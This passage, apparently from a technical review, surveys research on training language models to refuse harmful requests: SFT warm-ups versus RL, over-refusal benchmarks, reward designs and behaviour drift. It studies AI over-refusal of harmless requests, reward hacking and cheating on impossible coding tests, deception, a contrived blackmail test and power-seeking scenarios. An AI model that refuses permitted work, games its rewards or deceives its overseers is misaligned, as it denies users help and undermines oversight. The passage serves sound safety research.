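| SFT with matched examples | 1% | 59% | 2% |
| RL with Alpaca | 0% | 98% | 0.3% |
| RL with matched examples | 0% | 57% | 10% |

Matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal under both SFT and RL, despite being far fewer, but the model still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench prompts. They also made the model less safe, particularly under RL, where it answered 25% of the harmful requests in another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, instead of 8%.

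The SFT comparison probably overstates the benefit. A model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions shouldn't refuse 96% of school maths problems. With a similar mixture, the models in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* refused somewhat more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. How Xue and colleagues weighted the refusals may explain the difference. They also identified refusals by keywords, which can misclassify careful answers as refusals.

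A further test supports the idea that the harmless examples need to be close to the harmful ones. When the researchers rewrote the matched examples to be less similar to the original requests, refusals on a set of ordinary conversational prompts rose from 21% to 55%, and to 60% with still looser versions. The model also answered fewer harmful requests with the looser examples, so close matches involve some trade-off.

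Zhang and colleagues got a similar benefit by adding 1,300 *FalseReject* examples to 12,000 general ones when fine-tuning base models. Llama 3 8B's useful safety rate on *FalseReject* rose from 57% to 99%, with no loss of safety on harmful prompts. On hard OR-Bench prompts, which came from a different source, the rate rose only from 45% to 65%. Developers should therefore test on harmless prompts produced differently from the training data.

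For the wifi request, a matched prompt might ask how to get back into one's own router after forgetting the password. Including such pairs in both the warm-up and RL would help the model learn to base refusal on whose network it is, rather than on the mention of wifi or passwords.

### Removing the refusal statement

*Refuse without Refusal* (September 2026) changes the answers but not the requests, keeping only the rationale in each answer. When asked how to blow up a house, a model trained this way replied that doing so was illegal and dangerous, and suggested professional help for problems with the home.

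Like Llama, Mistral-7B improved on harmless prompts. It answered 75% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on rationales alone, compared with 49% after training on statements followed by rationales. On OKTest, another set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the figures were 77% and 55%. General abilities such as arithmetic and reading showed no consistent change.

Safety declined slightly. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of direct harmful requests, compliance rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. Because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, a developer might accept this increase for minor harms but not for help with weapons. One compromise would be to keep explicit refusals for the most dangerous categories, but the keyword experiment suggests that the model would then still refuse harmless requests containing words common in those categories.

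Developers can test the idea with prompting before fine-tuning. The researchers put five example conversations in the prompt of the untuned Llama model, two of them about safety. The model answered 81% of XSTest's harmless prompts when the safety examples contained only rationales, and 52% when they also contained refusal statements. The study didn't include RL, so it doesn't show whether the benefit of rationale-only training would last through a later RL stage.

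### Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately

Kim and Kumar, who also worked on TARS, changed the reward instead. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (June 2026), they argue that reasoning models often use their reasoning to justify a decision they would have made anyway. Their method, SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning), rewards a model for exploring how a request could lead to harm and then giving a safe answer. They hope this exploration helps the model recognise when a request has no harmful reading.

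They started from the 1.5-billion-parameter TARS model after its warm-up and trained it with GRPO on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. About a tenth of the harmless prompts came from OR-Bench. On a harmful prompt, a moderation tool rates the reasoning and the answer separately. If the highest harm ratings are m₁ for the reasoning and m₂ for the answer, the rewards are

reasoning reward = min(m₁, 0.3)

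answer reward = 1 − m₂

The cap of 0.3 removes any incentive to make the reasoning more harmful than that. On a harmless prompt, the whole rollout gets a single helpfulness reward, which is the average of a preference model's score and a judge's verdict on whether the answer was a refusal. This reward keeps the model from refusing everything.

Adding the two rewards together didn't work. The answers to harmful prompts soon became safe, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. This spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. SEAR therefore calculates separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer. If a rollout explores how a blackmail scheme would work and then helps with it, training can reinforce the exploration while discouraging the answer.

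Kim and Kumar measured resistance to two automated attacks and compliance with harmless prompts from XSTest, *FalseReject* and the Fortress benchmark. They combined the two rates as a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of their squares. SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 for the summed rewards, 0.892 for a reward based only on the final answer, and 0.909 for a seven-billion-parameter TARS model.

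Kim and Kumar also compared SEAR with SFT on the same prompts, from the same starting model. For each SFT demonstration, a model without safeguards wrote the harmful start of the reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued it towards a safe answer. The SFT model had a lower combined score than SEAR, and they conclude that SFT generalises less well than RL, especially to jailbreak attacks. They describe the SFT model as compliant but prone to over-refusal, which leaves its performance on harmless prompts unclear.

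The quadratic mean is a poor choice for this comparison because it favours unbalanced models. A model that refused everything would score about 0.71, while one with 70% on both measures would score 0.70. The two rates need to be compared directly to see how much of SEAR's gain comes from reduced over-refusal. The final model was also an average of four training runs, but so were the RL versions the researchers trained for comparison.

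SEAR did better than the other RL versions when the researchers replaced the start of the reasoning with harmful text. On one set of harmful requests, SEAR's answers averaged a safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the version trained only on its final answers. But SEAR's reasoning can contain the outline of a harmful plan even when it refuses, so a developer who shows the reasoning to users would need to filter it.

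### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to decide whether to answer a request. Safe completions, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, instead train the model to make the answer itself safe and useful. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a technical question about igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned to refuse, gave full specifications when the wording was neutral but refused when it sounded slightly more suspicious, although the information requested was the same.

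The reward is helpfulness (h) times safety (s). A well-explained refusal or a safe alternative also counts as helpful. The table uses invented scores for a question about how thieves steal cars.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Short refusal | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Overview of commonly known methods | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
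| Overview with some sensitive details | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The safe overview scores higher than both refusals, so this reward encourages the model to answer as much as it safely can. But the last row shows that, because the scores are multiplied, an answer with a minor violation can earn more than a completely safe one if it is sufficiently more helpful. The safety grader therefore has to lower the score sharply for even small amounts of dangerous detail.

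OpenAI compared two models that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, safe completions improved safety for dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Overall safety on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests was about the same for both models. Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness was more than one point higher with safe completions, on a four-point scale. Answers also earn points on this scale for safety advice and suitable alternatives, so the higher score doesn't mean the model gave more help with the harm.

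Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, but those models differ in much more than their safety training.

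Partial answers can still help a harmful project, and they reveal more than a flat refusal does. A general overview may tell someone which method to research next, and several harmless-looking answers may add up to a workable plan. In the controlled comparison, safe completions did slightly worse on safety for malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

OpenAI's policy partly addresses this objection by forbidding "meaningful facilitation", defined as anything that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, including troubleshooting and step-by-step guidance. If a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would otherwise give. Yuan and colleagues also found that unsafe answers tended to be less severe after safe-completion training. On prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as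 moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

This is a reasonable defence of individual answers, but it doesn't settle whether someone could combine them into a harmful plan. Both the reward and the evaluations score one final answer at a time. A better test would have people try to assemble such a plan over many conversations, using only answers that the policy allows, and compare their progress with that of people using a refusal-trained model.

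## Behaviour drift: what else the warm-up changes and what RL leaves in place

The SFT warm-up trains the model to imitate the demonstrations' tone, length, way of reasoning and sometimes their opinions, as well as their refusals. RL then changes mainly the traits that affect the reward. Other traits can last through RL, and some become more common.

### Two refusals with the same reward

Suppose that after a short warm-up a model answers the wifi request with a curt refusal 2% of the time, an explained refusal 1% of the time and instructions the other 97%. Both refusals earn a reward of 1 and the instructions earn 0. As in the earlier example of flawed demonstrations, RL favours whichever kind of refusal starts out more common.

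In the toy model that Geodesic published in July 2026, the logarithm of the ratio between two equally rewarded answers grows at the rate

(difference between their probabilities) × (their advantage)

The advantage stays positive as long as the model sometimes complies, so the more common refusal always gains on the rarer one. Following the exact gradients gives these figures:

| Instructions | Curt refusals | Explained refusals | Curt to explained |
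|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2% | 1% | 2 to 1 |
| 50% | 43% | 7% | 6 to 1 |
| 10% | 85% | 5% | 16 to 1 |
| 1% | 97% | 2% | 50 to 1 |

Explained refusals become more common at first, because any refusal earns more reward than compliance. Later they become rarer, although they still earn the full reward. If the warm-up had produced 2% explained refusals and 1% curt ones, the finished model would explain nearly all its refusals.

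In real training, the first refusal the model samples has a one-in-three chance of being explained, and a large update at that point could make explained refusals more likely than unexplained ones for the rest of the run.

Giving curt refusals a lower reward, say 0.8, might not help in a short run, because their logit would still rise about 1.6 times as fast at the start.

The same applies to the model's reasons for refusing. One model might decline the wifi request because the network belongs to someone else, and another because the request mentions hacking. Both would earn the same rewards on harmful prompts but behave differently when a user asks how to hack their own router. Geodesic simulated three runs that began with different mixtures of good and bad motives. Their success rates during training were indistinguishable, but only the run that started with mostly good motives behaved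 well on new tasks.

The researchers offer all this as intuition and write that the toy models "definitely aren't proof" of the same effects in language models. In a real network, answers share parameters, and a grader rarely gives two kinds of refusal exactly the same average score. The researchers suggest but have not yet run a direct experiment, which would involve training a harmless habit into a model during the warm-up, such as calling software bugs goblins, and measuring how often the habit appears after RL.

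### Selecting between learned behaviours

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiments on language models in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers correctly when the question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B. Bob does the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels.

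After SFT on 1,500 transcripts, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then ran RL on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. After that, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B. RL on questions labelled B had the opposite effect. The pattern also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels.

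RL never used a question labelled B, yet it completely changed how the model answered them. Similarly, if a warm-up links careful refusals of harmful requests with lecturing users who ask harmless ones, RL on the harmful requests could strengthen both habits.

Another experiment tested equal rewards with characters that answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. They made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the SFT transcripts, respectively. RL on questions labelled 2025 rewarded the 2025 and 2026 characters equally, since both answer them. The 2025 character started out about three times as common as the 2026 one and ended with 81% of the probability, which made it more than four times as common. This fits the toy model's prediction, although the change in the ratio may be small. A second round of RL, on questions labelled 2026, raised the 2026 character to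 96%. RL can therefore recover a behaviour that has become rare, provided the reward distinguishes it from the common one.

These are small, artificial demonstrations. The labels were explicit and the characters announced their names, whereas a real model's habits are harder to separate.

### Gemini with and without its later training

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested much larger models in June 2026 for *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The team took the versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, fine-tuned them on Gemini's SFT data, and compared them with the production versions, which had also been through RL and any other later stages.

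The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless requests that look harmful
- wrong decisions in written dilemmas, and signs that the model knew it was being tested
- cheating on a programming task in which a script timed the model's code
- unwanted behaviour on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers

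The SFT-only and production models had very similar scores, which the team had not expected. The team warns against applying the result to other model families and notes that future Gemini versions may differ.

In the discussion under the post, one reader asked how the pretrained models had scored without SFT. The team gives no such figures, so the result doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. Another reader suggested that Google's safety RL might be ineffective, in which case the comparison would be weak evidence about what a stronger RL stage could change. The tests might also miss the traits that RL affects.

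A third reader asked what counts as SFT. Demonstrations can come from a model that has already been through RL, in which case SFT on them would pass some of that RL's effects on to the SFT-only model. Gemini's SFT data is a full training mixture, so habits from a warm-up on a few hundred refusals may not last as well.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing the SFT demonstrations that show an unwanted trait is often a surprisingly poor way to prevent that trait in the model. The traits it examines in SFT-only Gemini are negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived test. A developer who has filtered the demonstrations therefore still has to test the model for the trait.

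### Opinions that SFT sets early

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of three to eight billion parameters expressed throughout training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral.

SFT changed the models' opinions quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Bhatia and colleagues compared WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, with Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. Neither was meant to teach opinions. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the run. Training on Alpaca hardly changed neutrality but raised support by 15 points. These shifts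 matched the data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The researchers suggest that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the WildChat answers and tended to avoid taking sides.

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the models on two standard sets of human or AI preferences, using PPO and two methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, DPO and SimPO. They conclude that this stage changed opinions little or not at all, but their figures are more mixed. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 13 points. On climate change, support rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, which is more than half the size of the largest SFT effect above.

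The smaller changes occurred because the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs took similar positions and differed mainly in style, which provided little training signal for changing the model's position. To test this, the researchers wrote 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO then changed the model's opinions substantially. PPO still barely changed them, probably because its KL penalty kept the model close to the SFT version. A weaker penalty allowed more change. A strong KL penalty can therefore preserve a habit from the warm-up even when the reward discourages it.

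Some traits taught early in training fade later. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well. A second copy got documents about AI systems that behave badly, and a third got neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training. The expected differences remained on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but mostly disappeared in conversations and agentic tasks. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour.

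This is compatible with the Gemini result. The documents described other AI systems, while demonstrations show the model's own replies. OpenAI's models also went through another SFT stage before RL, which may have replaced what they had learned from the documents. Still, a developer can't assume that a good trait from early training will last through later training.

### Why another source's text moves a model further

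SFT also tends to damage abilities unrelated to the new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with RL (GRPO with no KL penalty) on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. They trained the model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, with dozens of settings for each method, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost some. The loss was largest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp decline on the other benchmarks.

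The difference arises because SFT can train a model on text that it would almost never write itself. The model in the example above initially refuses 3% of the time. To refuse every time, it must move a KL divergence of at least ln(1/0.03), or about 3.5 nats, from that starting point. Refusing curtly every time requires only slightly more, about 3.9 nats. But if every demonstration is another company's stock sentence, which the starting model would write once in 100,000 answers, a model that learns to give only that reply ends up ln(100,000), or about 11.5 nats, from where it started.

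Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. They first used a small image network that could label an even digit with any even digit and an odd digit with any odd digit, so the task had many equally good solutions. In this network, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the parameters had moved accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

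They then worked out which correct labels were closest to the original network's own answers. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In another test, SFT on answers from an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. The damage therefore depends on how far the SFT examples are from what the model would have written, not on SFT itself.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying conditions, RL ends at the policy closest to the original that always earns the reward. For the two refusals, that policy would keep the original ratio of 2 to 1, whereas in Geodesic's model the ratio grows. The proof treats training as a series of complete reweightings, while Geodesic treats it as small changes to the logits. In practice the two results differ less than they seem to, because a shift to curt refusals adds only about 0.4 nats of divergence. A small divergence can protect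 a model's other abilities and still leave its refusals much worse.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on one task and measured the average loss in performance on others, including two safety datasets. The answers used for SFT came from Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives some of their results in percentage points, where negative losses are slight improvements.

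| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. Training on fresh samples was the main protection. SFT on a fixed set of the model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting, because the model soon differed from the version that had written them. Generating a new set at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting.

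Asking the model to write its own demonstrations is only a partial safeguard, because demonstrations written with a policy in the prompt may already differ from what the model would write without one. A developer could use these demonstrations for the first pass, then replace them with refusals sampled from the partly trained model, but only once that model refuses often enough to supply them.

Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but left the model worse at the new task. A developer can accept that trade in a warm-up because, unlike the SFT runs in these comparisons, it doesn't have to teach the whole task. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, divergence from the starting model did not always predict forgetting, so it is a useful early warning but can't replace testing the model's abilities directly.

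### When later RL has nothing to do with safety

Developers often continue with RL on mathematics or code, where a program can check the answers. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a paper from Amazon by Cho, Song and colleagues, examined whether this weakens a model's safety. They tested Qwen 2.5 models on five sets of harmful instructions before and after training. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3 percentage points after RL, but rose by about 25 points after SFT on worked reasoning.

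The comparison is biased towards RL, because the RL models had changed much less. The SFT models trained on many worked solutions, and their scores on the AIME competition rose from 13% to between 53% and 60%. The corresponding RL model trained on school mathematics problems and reached only 17%. A fair test would compare models that had gained the same ability, as Shenfeld and colleagues did.

On the largest set of harmful instructions, that RL model's share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, too large a change to attribute to chance with 1,000 prompts. The RL average obscures this increase partly because a mathematics model's answers became much less harmful. RL with checkable rewards probably damages safety less than SFT on reasoning, but developers still have to measure the effect.

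Cho and colleagues also show that if safe answers succeed exactly as often as unsafe ones, the optimal policy under a KL penalty leaves the share of safe answers unchanged. The same argument applies to any trait unrelated to success, such as politeness. It doesn't apply to the refusal stage, where the reward is designed to depend on safety.

### Unsafe answers that survive both stages

The starting model's unwanted behaviour can also last. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, from April 2026, reports on six student models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained on safety reasoning from seven teachers. The students learned to reason about harmful requests but still answered some of them. The researchers sampled eight answers to each request. For many requests where a single sample had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe, so the students had learned the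 safe behaviour but also kept the old one.

The researchers trace the unsafe answers to each student's original version. When a trained student answered unsafely, its token probabilities and internal activations were closer to the original's. From the eight samples, they therefore kept the one whose activations were least like the original's. Across three sets of attacks, this cut the success rate by an average of 28% to 35% after SFT. After GRPO it still cut the rate by 22% to 48%, so the resemblance to the original had lasted through RL. The method also lowered scores on mathematics and general knowledge by 5% to 11%.

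Part of the resemblance may be unavoidable. The demonstrations taught the model new text only for refusals, so its compliant answers will naturally look more like the original model's. The practical problem is the same either way. A request that gets five safe answers out of eight gives RL plenty of groups with both safe and unsafe answers to learn from. If some requests still get mixed answers after RL, they probably differ from the training prompts, so adding similar prompts to the training set is a sensible next step.

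The choice of teacher also caused drift. The largest teachers didn't always produce the safest students, and a weak teacher could make a student much less capable. One 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on mathematics and general knowledge after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

### Tests before and after training

A developer needs to test the starting model, the warmed-up model and the model after RL with the same prompts, format and sampling settings. If a trait appears after the warm-up and remains after RL, the demonstrations are the likely cause. If it appears only after RL, the reward or the choice of RL prompts is a more likely cause.

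Comparing answers prompt by prompt makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose accuracy on 500 questions falls from 80% to 76%. If the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, a gap of that size could easily be chance. But if 40 answers changed from right to wrong and only 20 from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about once in a hundred tries.

Honesty is the hardest of these traits to test, because a dishonest answer can look like a good one. OpenAI uses programming problems that can't be solved honestly, so any model that passes must have cheated. It also takes real conversations in which models tended to deceive the user, samples a new final reply and has another model check the reasoning for deception. Refusal training adds the risk that a model taught to say "I can't" will tell users it lacks an ability when it has only learned to decline.

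| Trait | What to test | Signs of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Mathematics, code, general knowledge and following instructions | Answers that were right become wrong, or ignore the requested format |
| Tone | Everyday requests and contested questions, with a judge who doesn't know which version wrote each answer | More apologies, lectures, stock phrases or evasive neutrality |
| Honesty | Impossible programming problems, conversations that have led to deception, and questions about the model's own abilities | Cheating, reasoning that contradicts the answer, or false claims of inability |
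| Refusals | Eight samples for each harmful and harmless request, in every category and in several formats | Occasional unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests, or curt refusals replacing explained ones |

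## When the warm-up can be skipped or replaced

Developers of reasoning models commonly run SFT on safe answers before RL with a safety reward, as *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes. SFT requires demonstrations, can make the model's answers less varied and can leave habits that RL doesn't remove. A developer might avoid these drawbacks by starting RL directly, or by making refusals more common in some other way. The strongest evidence for skipping SFT comes from mathematics.

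### RL on unfinished base models

Bansal and colleagues pretrained a model with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and saved copies during training. They trained each copy in three separate ways, with GRPO alone, with SFT alone on one worked solution per problem, and with SFT followed by GRPO. They continued each run until its results stopped improving.

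After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the share of GSM8K school math problems that the model solved on the first try from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, direct RL beat SFT on first-try accuracy and roughly matched SFT followed by RL, although the model trained with direct RL had never seen a worked solution.

Even the earliest of these copies had a success rate of 2%, at which a group of 32 rollouts, the size used here, contains at least one correct answer about 48% of the time. The researchers measured that rate with eight solved examples in the prompt, so it may have been lower at the start of RL, but the model also earned a small reward for using the right format.

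Direct RL raised both the success rate on one try and the chance that at least one of 32 tries succeeded. RL after SFT also raised the one-try rate but slightly lowered the chance of success within 32 tries. Researchers call this pattern sharpening, because the model concentrates on solutions it could already find. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT, not RL, restricts exploration.

That conclusion is weaker evidence against a warm-up than it sounds. SFT had already considerably raised success over 32 tries, and both routes ended at about the same level. The SFT stage was also long (five passes through the data) and used the same problems as RL. A light warm-up on separate prompts might not have the same effect.

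Direct RL also had clear limits:

- On MATH, a set of competition problems, it never caught up with SFT followed by RL. A model with four billion parameters didn't close the gap, but 10 billion more tokens of mathematical pretraining text largely did.
- With about 23 worked solutions per problem instead of one, SFT alone did better than RL over many tries, and SFT followed by RL did best on first tries.
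- Some runs from copies with 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining failed to improve on the test, although their training rewards looked almost the same as those of successful runs. An earlier web version of the work, *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026), explains that the researchers ran these copies with four random seeds and reported the best, so the 18% is a best-of-four result.

The model's success over several tries before RL predicted its success after RL well, which supports measuring the starting model first. Runs with 5 and 64 rollouts per problem ended with similar results, but those with 5 needed much less compute, especially on hard problems.

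### Why DeepSeek kept a small supervised start

R1-Zero is the best-known model to learn reasoning through RL alone. DeepSeek skipped SFT because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The scale of the run matters as much as the starting rate. Each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over the whole run, roughly 110 times as many as in TARS. In a run that long, even an answer with a probability of one in a million would turn up about five times. That would probably be too few to learn from, but whether an answer is ever sampled depends on the developer's budget.

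R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with SFT on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, then ran RL, a larger SFT stage and more RL. The table shows selected results from *DeepSeek-R1*, in percent. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, LiveCodeBench tests programming and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions.

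| Model | AIME | CNMO | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, RL only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| R1 after the small supervised start | 59.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| R1 after its first RL stage | 74.0 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| R1, finished | 79.8 | 78.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

The fairest comparison is between R1-Zero and R1 after its first RL stage. The version with a supervised start was much better at following instructions and programming, but worse at competition mathematics. But R1 also differed in being rewarded during RL for reasoning in a single language, which DeepSeek found slightly lowered performance.

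DeepSeek added the supervised start to make answers readable, which a reward for correctness doesn't teach. RL had not failed to find correct answers. The same reason could justify a warm-up for a model that already refuses often but curtly.

### Why refusals differ from mathematics

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but scoring a refusal usually requires a judge. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because models learn to exploit them in long runs. In R1's second RL stage, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. For tasks without a reliable reward, it relied on supervised data and ran RL for only hundreds of steps. If a developer has to keep refusal RL short for the same reason, rare refusals have fewer training steps in which to become common.

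The starting models differ too. DeepSeek says its base model had seen a great deal of reasoning in its pretraining text, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. That model had not then been trained to get mathematics wrong, whereas a helpful-only model has been trained to comply, so its initial refusal rate may be far below the initial success rates from which RL on mathematics has worked.

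In mathematics, one correct answer out of 32 tries is useful if a program can pick it out, but with harmful requests, one unsafe answer may be all that a persistent user needs. A model that refuses 99% of the time has about a 27% chance of complying at least once in 32 independent tries. Sharpening is therefore a drawback in mathematics but close to the goal for clearly harmful requests, provided that it doesn't spread to harmless ones.

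Learning to refuse probably carries over between prompts more easily than learning to solve mathematical problems does, so RL might need fewer early successes to teach it. No published experiment shows how many it needs.

### SFT and RL compared on harmful requests

*Beyond SFT*, a December 2025 paper by Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, argues for RL with safety data. It compares SFT on three safety reasoning datasets (STAR-1, R2D-R1 and SafeChain) with RL on the STAR-1 prompts. The reward came from a general preference model, so RL didn't need the demonstrations.

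The table gives results for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with seven billion parameters and for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on. AttaQ is a set of adversarial questions, and a reward model scores the answers from 0 to 1. AIR-Bench scores are the share of risky requests that the model refused. AIME scores are in percent.

| Training | R1 distilled: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME | Qwen3: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME |
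|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 39.6 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 60.1 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 42.6 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 67.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2 |

The choice of demonstrations mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL. SafeChain made Qwen3 much less safe, and R2D-R1 lowered its AIME score by 14 points. STAR-1 improved safety in both models and largely preserved their reasoning, although the distilled model lost nearly two points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. RL did better than SFT on STAR-1 in every column of the table, but some gaps are small. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3 scored 58.3% after RL and 59.8% after SFT.

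How well SFT worked also depended on how closely the demonstrations matched the model. STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score by 0.39 for the distilled model but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in STAR-1, and Granite assigned that text a lower probability than the distilled model did. Granite also had less room to improve because it started with a higher score. RL raised Granite's average score by more than 0.05.

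These results are consistent with the exploration argument, because RL already had plenty of refusals to strengthen. Before safety training, the two models in the table refused 26% and 40% of AIR-Bench requests. Even at the lower rate, eight answers to a request would include at least one refusal about 91% of the time if all requests were equally likely to be refused.

The study also doesn't compare RL alone with a short SFT stage followed by RL, which is the most important comparison for a warm-up. It shows that a developer can sometimes replace safety SFT with RL, but RL might still benefit from a supervised start. The researchers didn't test for over-refusal either. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench, so part of the gain could come from greater caution on all sensitive topics.

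### Changing the pretraining data

A developer could raise a base model's prior probability of refusing, before any assistant training, by changing its pretraining data. If many documents describe AI systems that behave well, the model should predict good behaviour more often when it continues a text about an AI assistant. RL would then have more of that behaviour to reward.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the safe option. The documents included news articles, research papers and fiction. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios about deception, power-seeking and similar risks, each with two actions to choose from.

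The ordinary base model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the one trained on the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most text about AI from the training data worked less well, with rates of 31% and 22% on the two sets of questions. After SFT and preference training, and with a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents.

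Adding the documents late in base training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After the same later training, a model that had read them throughout chose the bad action about 13% of the time, compared with 15% for a model that had read them only in the last 1% of base training. This makes the method far more practical because it avoids repeating a complete training run, which took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. The method lowered average scores across seven benchmarks by two to four percentage points.

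It isn't clear that training on added documents would produce refusals. Tice and colleagues tested whether models chose the better of two written actions, not whether they refused harmful requests, and they didn't run RL. Their later safety training did cover harmful requests, but after it the model trained on the added documents chose bad actions slightly more often than before. They attribute this to a mismatch between the documents, which dealt with deception and power, and the safety data, which dealt with misuse. If good behaviour in one area doesn't carry over to the other, documents meant to raise a model's initial probability of refusing would have to show assistants declining harmful requests and explaining why.

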